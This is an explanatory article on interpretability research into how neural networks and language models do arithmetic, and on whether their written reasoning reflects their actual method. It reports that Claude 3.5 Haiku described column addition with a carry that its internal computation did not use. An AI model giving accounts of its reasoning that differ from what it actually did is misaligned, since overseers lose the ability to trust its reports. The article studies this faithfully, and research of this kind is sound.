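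To add 3 and 5 modulo 7, take the point halfway between their marks at 154.3 and 257.1 degrees, which lies in the direction of 205.7 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 411.4 degrees, which is again the mark for 1. Neurons can do the doubling without multiplying the inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and absolute values are easy for them to compute.

The average has a weakness, which shows in the formula for the pizza's score:

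|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor, which the clock lacks, is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Modulo 7, the sums 4 + 4, 0 + 1, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. At k = 1, a clock would always give the right answer a score of 1.00, but a pizza would give it 1.00, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively. The problem is worst for numbers opposite each other. On a 12-hour face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so a single pizza cannot distinguish the first pair, which sums to 8, from the second, which sums to 10.

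Using several frequencies helps here too, because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be closer together on another. A pizza network got 32.8% of questions right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in its embeddings, and 91.4% when they kept three.

He and colleagues work out how much of this weakness remains when a network has every frequency at equal strength. In their idealised network, which adds the two inputs before they reach the neurons, the right answer gets the highest score, but there are also small false peaks at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the scores are proportional to 2.5 for the right answer, 0.75 for both 6 (twice 3) and 3 (twice 5, modulo 7), and −1 for everything else.

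Training settings can determine which of the two methods a network learns. Zhong and colleagues added an "attention rate", which runs from 0 (fixed attention) to 1 (standard attention), and trained many networks at different values. Networks appeared to use the pizza method at low rates and the clock method at high rates. The transition was fairly sharp and came at a higher rate in wider networks. All the networks compared answered every test question correctly.

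However, the comparison covers only networks with clean circles in their embeddings. 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones met Zhong and colleagues' strict standard for this. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the question of how these networks work for future study.

### One method or several

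Researchers disagree about whether the clock and the pizza are really different methods. The dispute is part of a larger one over universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks end up with similar internal mechanisms. If the hypothesis is false, researchers may have to study every trained network separately to learn how it works.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) generalised the rotation algorithm to any finite group, a type of mathematical structure that includes modular addition and the ways of reordering five objects. Their version replaces rotations with matrices. They use the term "weak universality" for their mixed results: the networks they trained all seemed to use this family of methods, but which matrices a network learned, and how many, varied with its random starting weights.

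Later findings cast doubt on even the weak version. Researchers examined networks trained on reorderings in the same way and found a different mechanism, based on subsets called cosets. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tested such explanations by trying to turn them into proofs of a network's accuracy. The coset explanation was too incomplete to give meaningful guarantees. A revised explanation gave them for most of the trained networks.

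*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock, the pizza and the solutions of networks without attention are all versions of one abstract algorithm. The algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

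On their account, a neuron is active when the answer belongs to a group of numbers that are close together on the neuron's circle. Neurons at other frequencies respond to other groups, and the right answer is the one number in all the groups. In the small example in the table above, the candidates with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2 at k = 1 and 1, 4 and 5 at k = 2, so only 1 is in both groups.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies a network needs to score the correct answer well above the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so a handful can be enough even when the modulus is large. They counted the frequencies in trained networks and found that the numbers followed this pattern.

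An abstract algorithm can still have different implementations. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures. In a 2025 sequel, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that the implementations are nearly the same too. In one clock and one pizza that Zhong and colleagues had trained, they found that the inputs to the neurons formed a flat disc, the shape that comes from averaging points on a circle. They then trained 703 networks of each type and found the two types almost indistinguishable. They conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

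Their results differed for networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. The inputs to the neurons then form a torus, or doughnut shape, and activity hardly depends on the difference between a and b. Sager and colleagues' newer experiments fit this, since their networks also received the numbers side by side and none showed the pizza algorithm's dependence on a − b.

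Sager and colleagues also varied the learning rule, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier-based method. The method occupied the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer with standard training, and about 254 with a modified rule. Their account is less complete than Nanda and colleagues', because the rotation formula explained only 57% of the variance in the standard networks' scores. But the fitted formula alone gave the correct answer to every unseen question.

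Evidence since 2025 favours the view that networks, at least those with clean circles, share a method when it is described in terms of angles and several frequencies. The finer steps are less settled, which affects what would count as an accurate report. "Turn each number into an angle, add the angles and read off the answer" is easy to follow and describes the clock method well, but it simplifies what happens in a network that averages two points and doubles the direction. A more accurate report of that network's method would be harder for a person to check.

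### Multiplying by adding logarithms

Small networks can also grok modular multiplication. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), transformers took 0.69 times as long to grok multiplication as addition. The method for multiplication was harder to identify. Earlier researchers looked for a few strong frequencies, as in addition, but found some of every frequency with no clear pattern.

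*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that the pattern appears when the numbers are reordered. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and modular arithmetic has its own version, the discrete logarithm. It is defined using a generator, a number whose powers run through all the numbers from 1 up to one less than the modulus. The discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent to which the generator is raised to produce it.

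The number 3 is a generator modulo 7. Its powers, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. To multiply 2 by 4, we add their logarithms, which are 2 and 4, to get 6. Because the powers repeat every six steps, 6 counts as 0, and the answer is 3⁰ = 1. Multiplying directly gives the same result, since 2 × 4 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7. On a circle with six evenly spaced marks, starting with 1 at 0 degrees, 2 sits at 120 degrees and 4 at 240. Adding these angles gives a full turn, which ends at the mark for 1.

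Nguyen used the same design and training settings as Nanda and colleagues but changed the task to multiplication modulo 113. With the numbers in their usual order, no frequency stood out in the embeddings, and none of the 512 neurons was tuned to a single frequency. After Nguyen reordered the numbers by discrete logarithm, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the neurons had more than 85% of their signal at one frequency. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when a few dominate, rose from 0.07 to 0.58. The network seems to convert numbers to logarithms in its embeddings and then add them by rotation.

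In follow-up tests on ten primes from 59 to 113, every network had between four and seven strong frequencies. Nguyen calls the mechanism universal, but only about 80% of the networks trained with different random seeds for the modulus 113 clearly showed it. The evidence is also weaker than for addition, because it consists of patterns and fits, without ablations like those of Nanda and colleagues to test whether the network depends on those patterns.

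A correct method looked like noise until someone found suitable coordinates for describing it, although the networks in Nguyen's study were no simpler than those in the earlier studies. Other correct methods that nobody has recognised yet could look like noise for the same reason.

### Correct methods that nobody taught

These networks were trained only on pairs of symbols and the correct answers, with no angles or logarithms, and many of them learned to use rotation. The method also appears in a network that draws its answer instead of choosing from a list. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, a type of network that turns noise into images. Pictures of the letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22, and the model had to draw the letter for the sum. It grokked the task,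 and the team found in it the same products of sines and cosines as in the two identities above.

The method seems more or less foreign depending on the level of description. Zhong and colleagues call the clock method familiar, because anyone who reads a clock face adds in roughly this way, and people once routinely used slide rules to multiply by adding logarithms. But people don't work out 3 + 5 modulo 7 by placing the numbers on several circles and adding up cosines.

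The rotation method is also sound reasoning, so a step grader would be wrong to reject it as strange. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that finding a general addition circuit is a reason to trust a model on sums nobody has tested, as long as that circuit still controls the output.

These experiments cannot show how such a grader would affect a network. The networks write no steps and receive no reward for steps, so nothing in their training pushes them to report their method or use a different one. They also had little chance to learn column addition, the canonical method, because it needs digits and they never saw any. Modular arithmetic is circular by definition, so it suits rotation unusually well. Language models read digits and have seen many worked sums in training, so they have had ample opportunity to learn to carry, yet researchers have found rotation inside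 them too.

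## How language models add and how they say they add

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model can answer 95 without writing out any steps. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described column addition with a carried 1, but they found a different method inside the network.

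### Two paths to 95

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore studied Haiku through a replacement model, which approximately reproduces Haiku's activations using 30 million artificial units called features. Few features are active at once, and many respond to something a person can name, such as numbers ending in 6. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how the active features affect one another and the output. The graph describes the replacement model, so they changed the corresponding activity in Haiku itself to see if the effects matched those in the graph.

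The researchers recorded each addition feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to learn what it responds to. The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One estimates the answer. Features for the approximate size of the inputs activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Later layers combine the two results. The estimate can be several units off without making the answer wrong, because 95 is the only number ending in 5 within five of 92.

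The lookup step is necessary because a feature adds up a contribution from each input number and becomes active if the total is above zero. A single feature that detected every pair making 5 would need positive totals for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the same four contributions also make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those would be positive too, and the feature would respond to a wrong pair. Features for narrower combinations avoid this, and later features can build on them.

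The Anthropic team tested the paths by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal activity. When they did this to the features for a last digit of 6, the last-digit path shut down, the size path stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. That answer has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for approximate size weakened the size path without affecting the last-digit path.

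The answer 98 is consistent with carrying, since 9 + 9 also carries a 1. The stronger evidence against carrying is that the estimate of about 92 remained when the last-digit path was shut down, because in column addition the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones.

Haiku also reuses the lookup feature for 6 and 9 outside explicit sums. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36, and the feature is active when Haiku predicts that year in a citation. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

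### Three accounts of other models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe arithmetic quite differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three openly available models with six to eight billion parameters each, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They argue that language models add using a form of the clock algorithm, the method of adding angles that Nanda and colleagues found in a small network.

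In these models, the activations for a number encode its position along a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combined shape a helix. The numbers 36 and 46 are at the same point on the circle that repeats every 10, so this circle records the last digit. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for the two inputs to the last position in the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

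Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by running a model on one sum and replacing its activations for the first number with a fitted helix for another number. This raised the score of the new correct answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real activations for that number. The fitted helix therefore carries most of the information the model uses. But they could not isolate the addition step itself, which turns two helices into one.

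In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already studied two of the same models, along with Llama 3 8B and 70B, and found no single algorithm. They argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each make some answers more likely. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each adds a little to the score of the correct answer, 158, and together they make it the highest.

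About 200 neurons per layer in the second half of Llama 3 8B were enough to get arithmetic right. A program matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule, based on whether the sums that most activated a neuron overlapped enough with those the rule covers. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Nikankin and colleagues partly attribute the limited drop to other rules that still favour the right answer.

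The third account, from the interpretability company Goodfire, is *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which examined how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though its activations arrange the months in a circle, which could plausibly let it rotate August by six places, much as a small network does in modular addition. The same 28 neurons, all in layer 18, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

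Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains the model's addition in terms of remainders. To add 6 and 8, the neurons add remainders on each circle. Dividing by 2 leaves remainders of 0 and 0, which add up to 0. Dividing by 5 leaves 1 and 3, which add up to 4. Dividing by 10 leaves 6 and 8, whose sum, 14, has a last digit of 4. The numbers 4 and 24 also fit these results, and circles with longer periods distinguish them from 14.

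To test whether the tasks share this mechanism, Feucht and colleagues copied the part of the activations that encodes the sum from one task to another. When they copied it from 6 + 8 into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. When they copied it from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, Llama tended to answer 14 and never named a month. This suggests that layer 18 holds a number that later layers convert.

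### Where the accounts conflict

The heuristics and helix accounts disagree partly about how to describe the same neurons. Two of Goodfire's 28 neurons, for example, track whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues removed these two, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring numbers, which have the wrong parity. In the heuristics account, such a neuron follows a simple rule about even numbers, while in the helix account it reads or writes a position on the circle that repeats every 2.

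The real disagreement is over whether the rules form one procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a sequence of stages that build and then read a helix. Nikankin and colleagues find an unordered collection of rules and see circular features as only part of a more complex mechanism. Some of Haiku's features, including those for numbers that start with particular digits, also fit the circles badly. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the clock may be one method among several, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for the sum had less effect than in the other two models.

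Each study also measured how much of the model's behaviour its account could reproduce, but the measurements are not equivalent.

| Account | Model | What the researchers kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock on helices (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J | Formulas in place of the real inputs to about 1% of neurons | About 75% of the performance with the real inputs |
| Bag of heuristics (Nikankin and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | The attention heads and layers that matter most for arithmetic | 96% of the full model's performance, based on the score of the right answer |
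| Shared addition module (Feucht and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 28 neurons in layer 18, with every other layer intact | 86% of sums correct, against 95% normally |

The 96% figure means that Nikankin and colleagues found where the arithmetic happens, not that their list of rules explains 96% of it. The 86% figure comes from a network with all its other layers still working. Removing the 28 neurons is a stricter test of their importance, and it cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. Only the 75% figure comes from testing a formula for what the neurons respond to, and that test still leaves the central step unexplained.

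None of the three accounts includes a carried 1, perhaps partly because of how the models receive numbers. GPT-J, Pythia and the Llama models take in a short number such as 36 as a single token, as do the small networks trained on modular addition. Google's Gemma 2 9B receives each digit separately, and Kantamneni and Tegmark expect it to need additional steps to combine them. Nikankin and colleagues caution that a similar analysis of such a model might lead to a different conclusion.

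### Harder inputs

Column addition works for numbers of any length because each column is a small sum of the same kind, but a collection of rules isn't guaranteed to. On sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%, and all three did worse when the numbers were larger. When Feucht and colleagues kept only the 28 addition neurons in layer 18, most of the new errors also came from sums where both numbers were large. They suspect their selection left out neurons for the circles with long periods, which distinguish large numbers.

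Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers and found more relevant neurons on average for the incorrect ones, so the models don't seem to fail because too few rules apply. The total push towards the right answer was slightly weaker for the incorrect answers, but the difference was too small to be more than a partial explanation.

Errors can also arise after the addition. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay et al., 2026) extended the months test to much longer intervals. Llama 3.1 8B was always right when the month's number and the interval added up to 12 or less, but got only 36.3% of all questions right. Feucht and colleagues looked inside the model on questions it had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", and recovered the correct sum (30 in this case) in 63% of their interventions. For many of these questions, the model had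 added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

The form of a problem also affects accuracy. Llama 3 8B solved 75.4% of a set of multiplication problems written in ordinary symbols and 96.9% of the same problems written as Python code. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that a compact set of neurons is important across symbols, code and word problems. When the model solved a problem in one form but failed it in another, they copied these neurons' activity from the solved version into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. The solved version already contained the right answer, so this is better evidence that these neurons carry the answer than of why the other attempt failed.

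These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on plain arithmetic shows that newer ones fail far less often. The studies do not show whether newer models use better versions of the same methods or different methods.

### What the tools miss

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs showed only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The replacement model does not reproduce every activation, and the researchers group its features by hand. They also take Haiku's attention patterns as given, so the graphs cannot explain why information moves from one token to another. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human work.

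Some interventions also gave results that the proposed mechanism did not predict. Suppressing Haiku's features for a final 6 produced the last digit of 9 + 9, so suppressing those for a final 9 might be expected to produce the last digit of 6 + 6 and an answer of 92, but Haiku answered 91. When Feucht and colleagues copied the sum for "six months after August" into an addition problem, the probabilities of both 14 and 114 rose. They suggest that the model leaves the hundreds digit unspecified because it never needs one for months.

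Goodfire's researchers could steer Llama to a chosen month by moving its activations around the circles, but only after making the circles ten times their normal size, so Goodfire calls its own story "compelling, but incomplete." Todd and colleagues later found a more serious gap. They fine-tuned Llama to place numbers more accurately on the circles, without training it on any answers, and its accuracy on the months questions rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. Copying the sharper circles into the original model raised accuracy only to 37.3%, so the training must have changed something else that mattered.

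These results weaken any claim to fully explain how a language model adds, but they do much less to support the idea that Haiku was using column addition. In Haiku, researchers changed the last digit and the estimated size separately. In the other models, researchers changed answers by altering a sum that the model held as a whole number.

### Carrying the 1

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. They then asked, "Briefly, how did you get that?" Haiku replied that it had "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". The researchers' graph for the answer 95 in this conversation showed the same input, lookup and sum features as for the bare sum, so the conversational question had not switched Haiku to column addition.

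The explanation is partly right. Haiku does have a component that links a final 6 and a final 9 to a final 5, and many people have memorised the same fact. But the explanation is wrong about the carry and the separate addition of the tens. An accurate version would be something like "the total was around 92 and had to end in 5". A person could easily follow that, although it differs from how schools usually teach addition.

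Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because Haiku learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Human-written text contains many explanations of sums, and a model that learns to predict such text learns to produce similar ones. Haiku's method of adding came from training that strengthened whatever internal computation made the right number more likely. Neither process requires the explanation to match the computation. Imitation could therefore produce a textbook account even without a grader that rewards textbook steps.

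Haiku may also have no usable access to its own method. Some activations from the pass that produced 95 remain available while it writes an explanation, but describing them accurately is a separate skill, and ordinary text contains few examples of it. One exchange cannot establish Anthropic's claim that Haiku seems to be unaware of its strategy, because "how did you get that?" can also be a request for a way to check the answer, and column addition is a good reply to that request.

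Haiku wrote 95 before it began to explain, so the explanation could not have helped produce that answer. The exchange shows that a model's account of its method can differ from the method it used, but steps written before an answer may still affect that answer.

If Haiku had written out the column addition first, later passes could have read the 15 and the carried 1 from the text. The carry might then have been a load-bearing step, one the model uses, so that changing it would change what follows. Even if Haiku had still used its internal lookup for 6 + 9, the written steps would accurately describe how it reached 95.

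Haiku can also use an intermediate result without writing it down. When it completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, its features for 4 + 5 feed into the multiplication. So the steps a model writes before an answer might be part of the computation or might only accompany it, and Anthropic's study of Haiku includes examples of both.

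## What a network learns when it is trained on written steps

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned from text that contains many worked sums, yet it added 36 and 59 without carrying a 1. There is too much of that text for anyone to tell which parts shaped its method. In smaller experiments, researchers choose the written steps themselves, train a network on them, and look inside it or test how different steps affect its answers.

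Most of these experiments train the network by imitation, correcting it wherever its token-by-token predictions differ from a given text. When written steps are rewarded instead, the network generates its own steps and a grader scores them. Imitation training gives the network no opportunity to report its own method instead of writing out the textbook one, so these experiments can show what a network learns from written steps, but not which steps a reward would reinforce.

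### Taking the steps away

Implicit chain of thought trains a network to do internally what it would otherwise write out. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the method, training one network to reproduce the internal states of another that writes out its steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler procedure that works better. They train a network to write all the steps, then delete the first few tokens of the steps and train it further, repeating this until no steps remain between the question and the answer.

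For 12 × 34, the written steps add 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360. The steps and the answer list digits in reverse, units first, so the network learns to write 8 4 + 0 6 3 and then the answer, 8 0 4. If each stage of training removes one token from the start of the steps, they begin with the 4 after the first stage and with the plus sign after the second, and they are gone after the sixth.

Write x for the problem, z₁ to z_m for the tokens of the steps, y for the answer and s for the number of tokens removed so far. Training minimises

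−log P(y, z₁₊ₛ, …, z_m | x)

When s reaches m, this loss is the same as in ordinary training on questions and answers. The network ends up with a task it might never have learned if it had started with it.

GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, learned in this way to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy and no written steps. After ordinary training on questions and answers, it got 29% of four-digit problems right and 1% of five-digit ones. The steps for word problems were harder to internalise. On GSM8K, the larger Mistral 7B got 51% right without writing steps, compared with 38% after ordinary training and 68% when it wrote them.

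### Inside a network that multiplies

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) used this procedure on a much smaller network, with two layers of four attention heads each, so that they could study what it had learned. It got 100% of four-digit by four-digit multiplications right. When trained only on questions and answers, the same design got under 1% right, and so did a 12-layer network. These two networks still got about 80% of individual digits right, but never learned the middle digits of the answer.

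The middle digits are difficult because they depend on so much of the input. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units. Column k of the answer collects every product of two digits whose positions add up to k:

s_k = Σ a_i b_j, over all i + j = k

Let r_{k−1} be the carry from the column before, which is 0 for the first column. Then

ĉ_k = s_k + r_{k−1}

c_k = ĉ_k mod 10

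r_k = ⌊ĉ_k / 10⌋

The answer digit c_k is the last digit of ĉ_k, and the new carry r_k is whatever stands in front of that digit. Bai and colleagues call ĉ_k the running sum. For 12 × 34:

| Column | Digit products | s_k | Carry in | ĉ_k | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

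Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each answer digit. In the successful network, the answer digits depended on the inputs specified by the formulas. In the failed one, the links from the early input digits to the middle of the answer were missing. A linear probe also recovered ĉ_k much more accurately from the successful network's activations than from the failed network's.

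The attention patterns suggest how the network gathers the products. At each position, a first-layer head attends to just one digit from each number and stores the pair there. Second-layer heads later attend to the positions that hold the required pairs. Computing c₂ requires a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, as well as the products that determine the carry. The network stores the first pair at the position of b₀ and the other two at the position of b₂.

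A head stores a weighted average of two vectors, one for each digit. The average of the vectors for 3 and 4 records that those digits belong together, much as Haiku's lookup features do for a final 6 and a final 9. It does not give their product, 12, which a later stage presumably supplies.

The network represents single digits with the kind of waves that small networks use for modular addition. In a three-dimensional plot of its final activations, the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism. The even digits form one pentagon, in the order 0, 4, 8, 2, 6, and the odd digits form the other, with each digit opposite the one that differs from it by 5. Six wave terms explain 99% of the variance in these activations and 84% in the embeddings. Six such terms would explain about 56% of the variance in ten random numbers, which makes the 84% less impressive.

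The training text never showed ĉ_k, though a person would understand it easily. The text does long multiplication row by row. For 8331 × 5015, it multiplies 8331 by each digit of 5015 in turn, giving 41,655, then 83,310, then 0, then 41,655,000, and keeps a running total. The quantities found inside the network belong to a column-by-column method. In the 12 × 34 example, the second column's total of 10 appears nowhere in the written steps. Bai and colleagues probed for ĉ_k and not for the row totals, so the network may compute those too. But the evidence so far suggests that it learned a different human procedure from the one it was trained on, and that it carries this procedure out with representations no person would use.

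They also tried dropping the written steps entirely. Instead, they attached a simple readout to two second-layer attention heads and added a term to the training loss:

L = L_LM + λ · average of (z_k − ĉ_k)²

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the text, z_k is a readout's estimate of the running sum at digit k, and λ weights the extra term. This network reached 99%. Its attention formed a similar pattern of stored pairs, plus one head that attended to all the necessary digits at once.

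Written steps were therefore only one way to get the network to represent the right intermediate quantity. The extra loss is in a sense a purer form of process supervision than any grader of text, because it acts on the activations. Bai and colleagues could use it only because they already knew which quantity to train for.

### A carry that nobody wrote down

In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small networks on questions and answers, with no written steps or extra loss, and put a space between the digits. Accuracy on four-digit multiplication rose from 1% to 89% in the best of three runs (the other two reached 80% and 78%). They suggest that each space gives the network a position where it can prepare the next digit without also having to represent a digit there.

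In the best network, the activations at these spaces formed rings, and the angle around the ring matched the carry into the column (up to 30). To test whether the network used this angle, Satariyan and colleagues took pairs of problems with the same or nearly the same column sum but different carries, and copied the activations at one space from one problem into the other. For column 3, the answer digit changed by exactly the difference between the carries in 95% to 100% of cases. The effect was partial in columns 4 to 6, where the network seems to assemble the carry at a neighbouring position first. This is stronger evidence than the probes and attention maps in Bai and colleagues' study, because it shows that the activations affect the answer.

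A network can learn to carry digits in addition without being shown that step. Finding a familiar quantity inside a network is therefore not good evidence that the network learned it from human steps, since the task itself may require something like it.

Networks can still work in an unfamiliar order. Satariyan and colleagues' networks write the leftmost digit first, although a person would have to work through the carries from the right to know it. According to *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), networks trained on addition also master the digits from left to right, although carries move from right to left.

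### When two methods count as the same

Whether these networks do something a pupil could do on paper depends on how they are described. "Multiply pairs of digits, add up each column and carry" describes something a pupil could do, but "keep the carry as an angle on a ring" does not. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) concerns what the neuroscientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, which lies between a system's observable behaviour and its smallest parts. Its theory provides a way to check whether an algorithm proposed at that level accurately describes a network.

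The check needs an algorithm and a translation from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is a change made inside the network. The function ω translates that change into a change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting state into a state of the algorithm. Changing the network and translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the change and running the algorithm with it. If this holds for every change considered, the network implements the algorithm under that translation.

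*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis might be that the network adds the first two and then the third. To test this, the network is run on 1 + 2 + 3, but the activations that supposedly hold 1 + 2 are replaced with the corresponding ones from a run on 4 + 5 + 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network will answer 9 + 3, or 12. A network that adds all three numbers at once would give the same answers in normal use but fail this test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) turns the test into a training method that adjusts a network until such swaps have the same effects as they would in a chosen algorithm. Like Bai and colleagues' extra loss, this training directly shapes the network's internal method instead of its text.

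Passing the test doesn't prove which algorithm a network uses. Satariyan and colleagues point out that, because they matched the problems on their column sums, the activations they copied might hold either the carry alone or the column total with the carry already added. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports the general problem that several algorithms can pass such tests on the same network.

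The choice of translation matters even more. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. It also reports perfect scores for language models with random weights on a task of working out which person a sentence refers to. These models had learned nothing, so the scores must have come from the translation. Allowing only linear translations prevents this, but it assumes that networks store information in a linear form, and some may not.

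Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the proof but don't think it makes the idea useless. They think a network can implement an algorithm in this minimal sense without the algorithm explaining much. A good explanation should also help predict what the network will do with new inputs, and a contrived translation probably won't. By that standard, the carry is a useful description of Satariyan and colleagues' networks, because their remaining mistakes are almost always off by one, as they would be if the carry were slightly wrong. A small error in the angle that represents a digit would also cause off-by-one mistakes, so the familiar description and the unfamiliar one lead to much the same predictions here.

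Whether written steps accurately report a network's method depends on the level at which they describe it. If a network multiplies column by column, "2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, write 0, carry 1" could be a true account of what it does, while "12 × 4 = 48" might not describe anything it does, though a grader would accept both.

### Steps that belong to another problem

Written steps can also improve a network's answers without describing how it reaches them. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained networks of about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The written steps were a log of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first, and a program could check every entry. For some networks, they shuffled the logs so that each maze came with the log from a different maze, followed by its own correct path.

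They then trained the networks further with a reward for correct paths. The results below are for new mazes of the kind each network was trained on.

| Training mazes | Logs in training | Correct paths | Correct paths with a valid log | Correct paths after reward | Correct paths with a valid log after reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
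| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

The networks trained on swapped logs did better than those trained on correct ones, although their logs were never valid for the maze they were solving and so did not describe whatever method found the path. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the logs, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%, which they take as a sign that consistency matters more than correctness. They argue that written steps can help without having a meaning people can interpret, not that the steps can never have one.

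Some of the same researchers later found a limit to this. Puduppully and colleagues trained a network on synthetic school problems after swapping the steps between problems. It correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range, fewer than the 88% for a network trained without steps. On problems with fifteen operations, the longest in training, the network trained on swapped steps got 20% right, compared with 99% for one trained on valid steps. On longer problems, it did little better than always answering zero, while the network trained on valid steps got between 58% and 83% right.

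Irrelevant steps helped greatly with the mazes but did not help with the school problems. This may be because the network writes a maze path one move at a time, which gives it many more passes to compute. The answer to a school problem is a single number, so a network that cannot use its written steps has to do the whole calculation before it writes that number.

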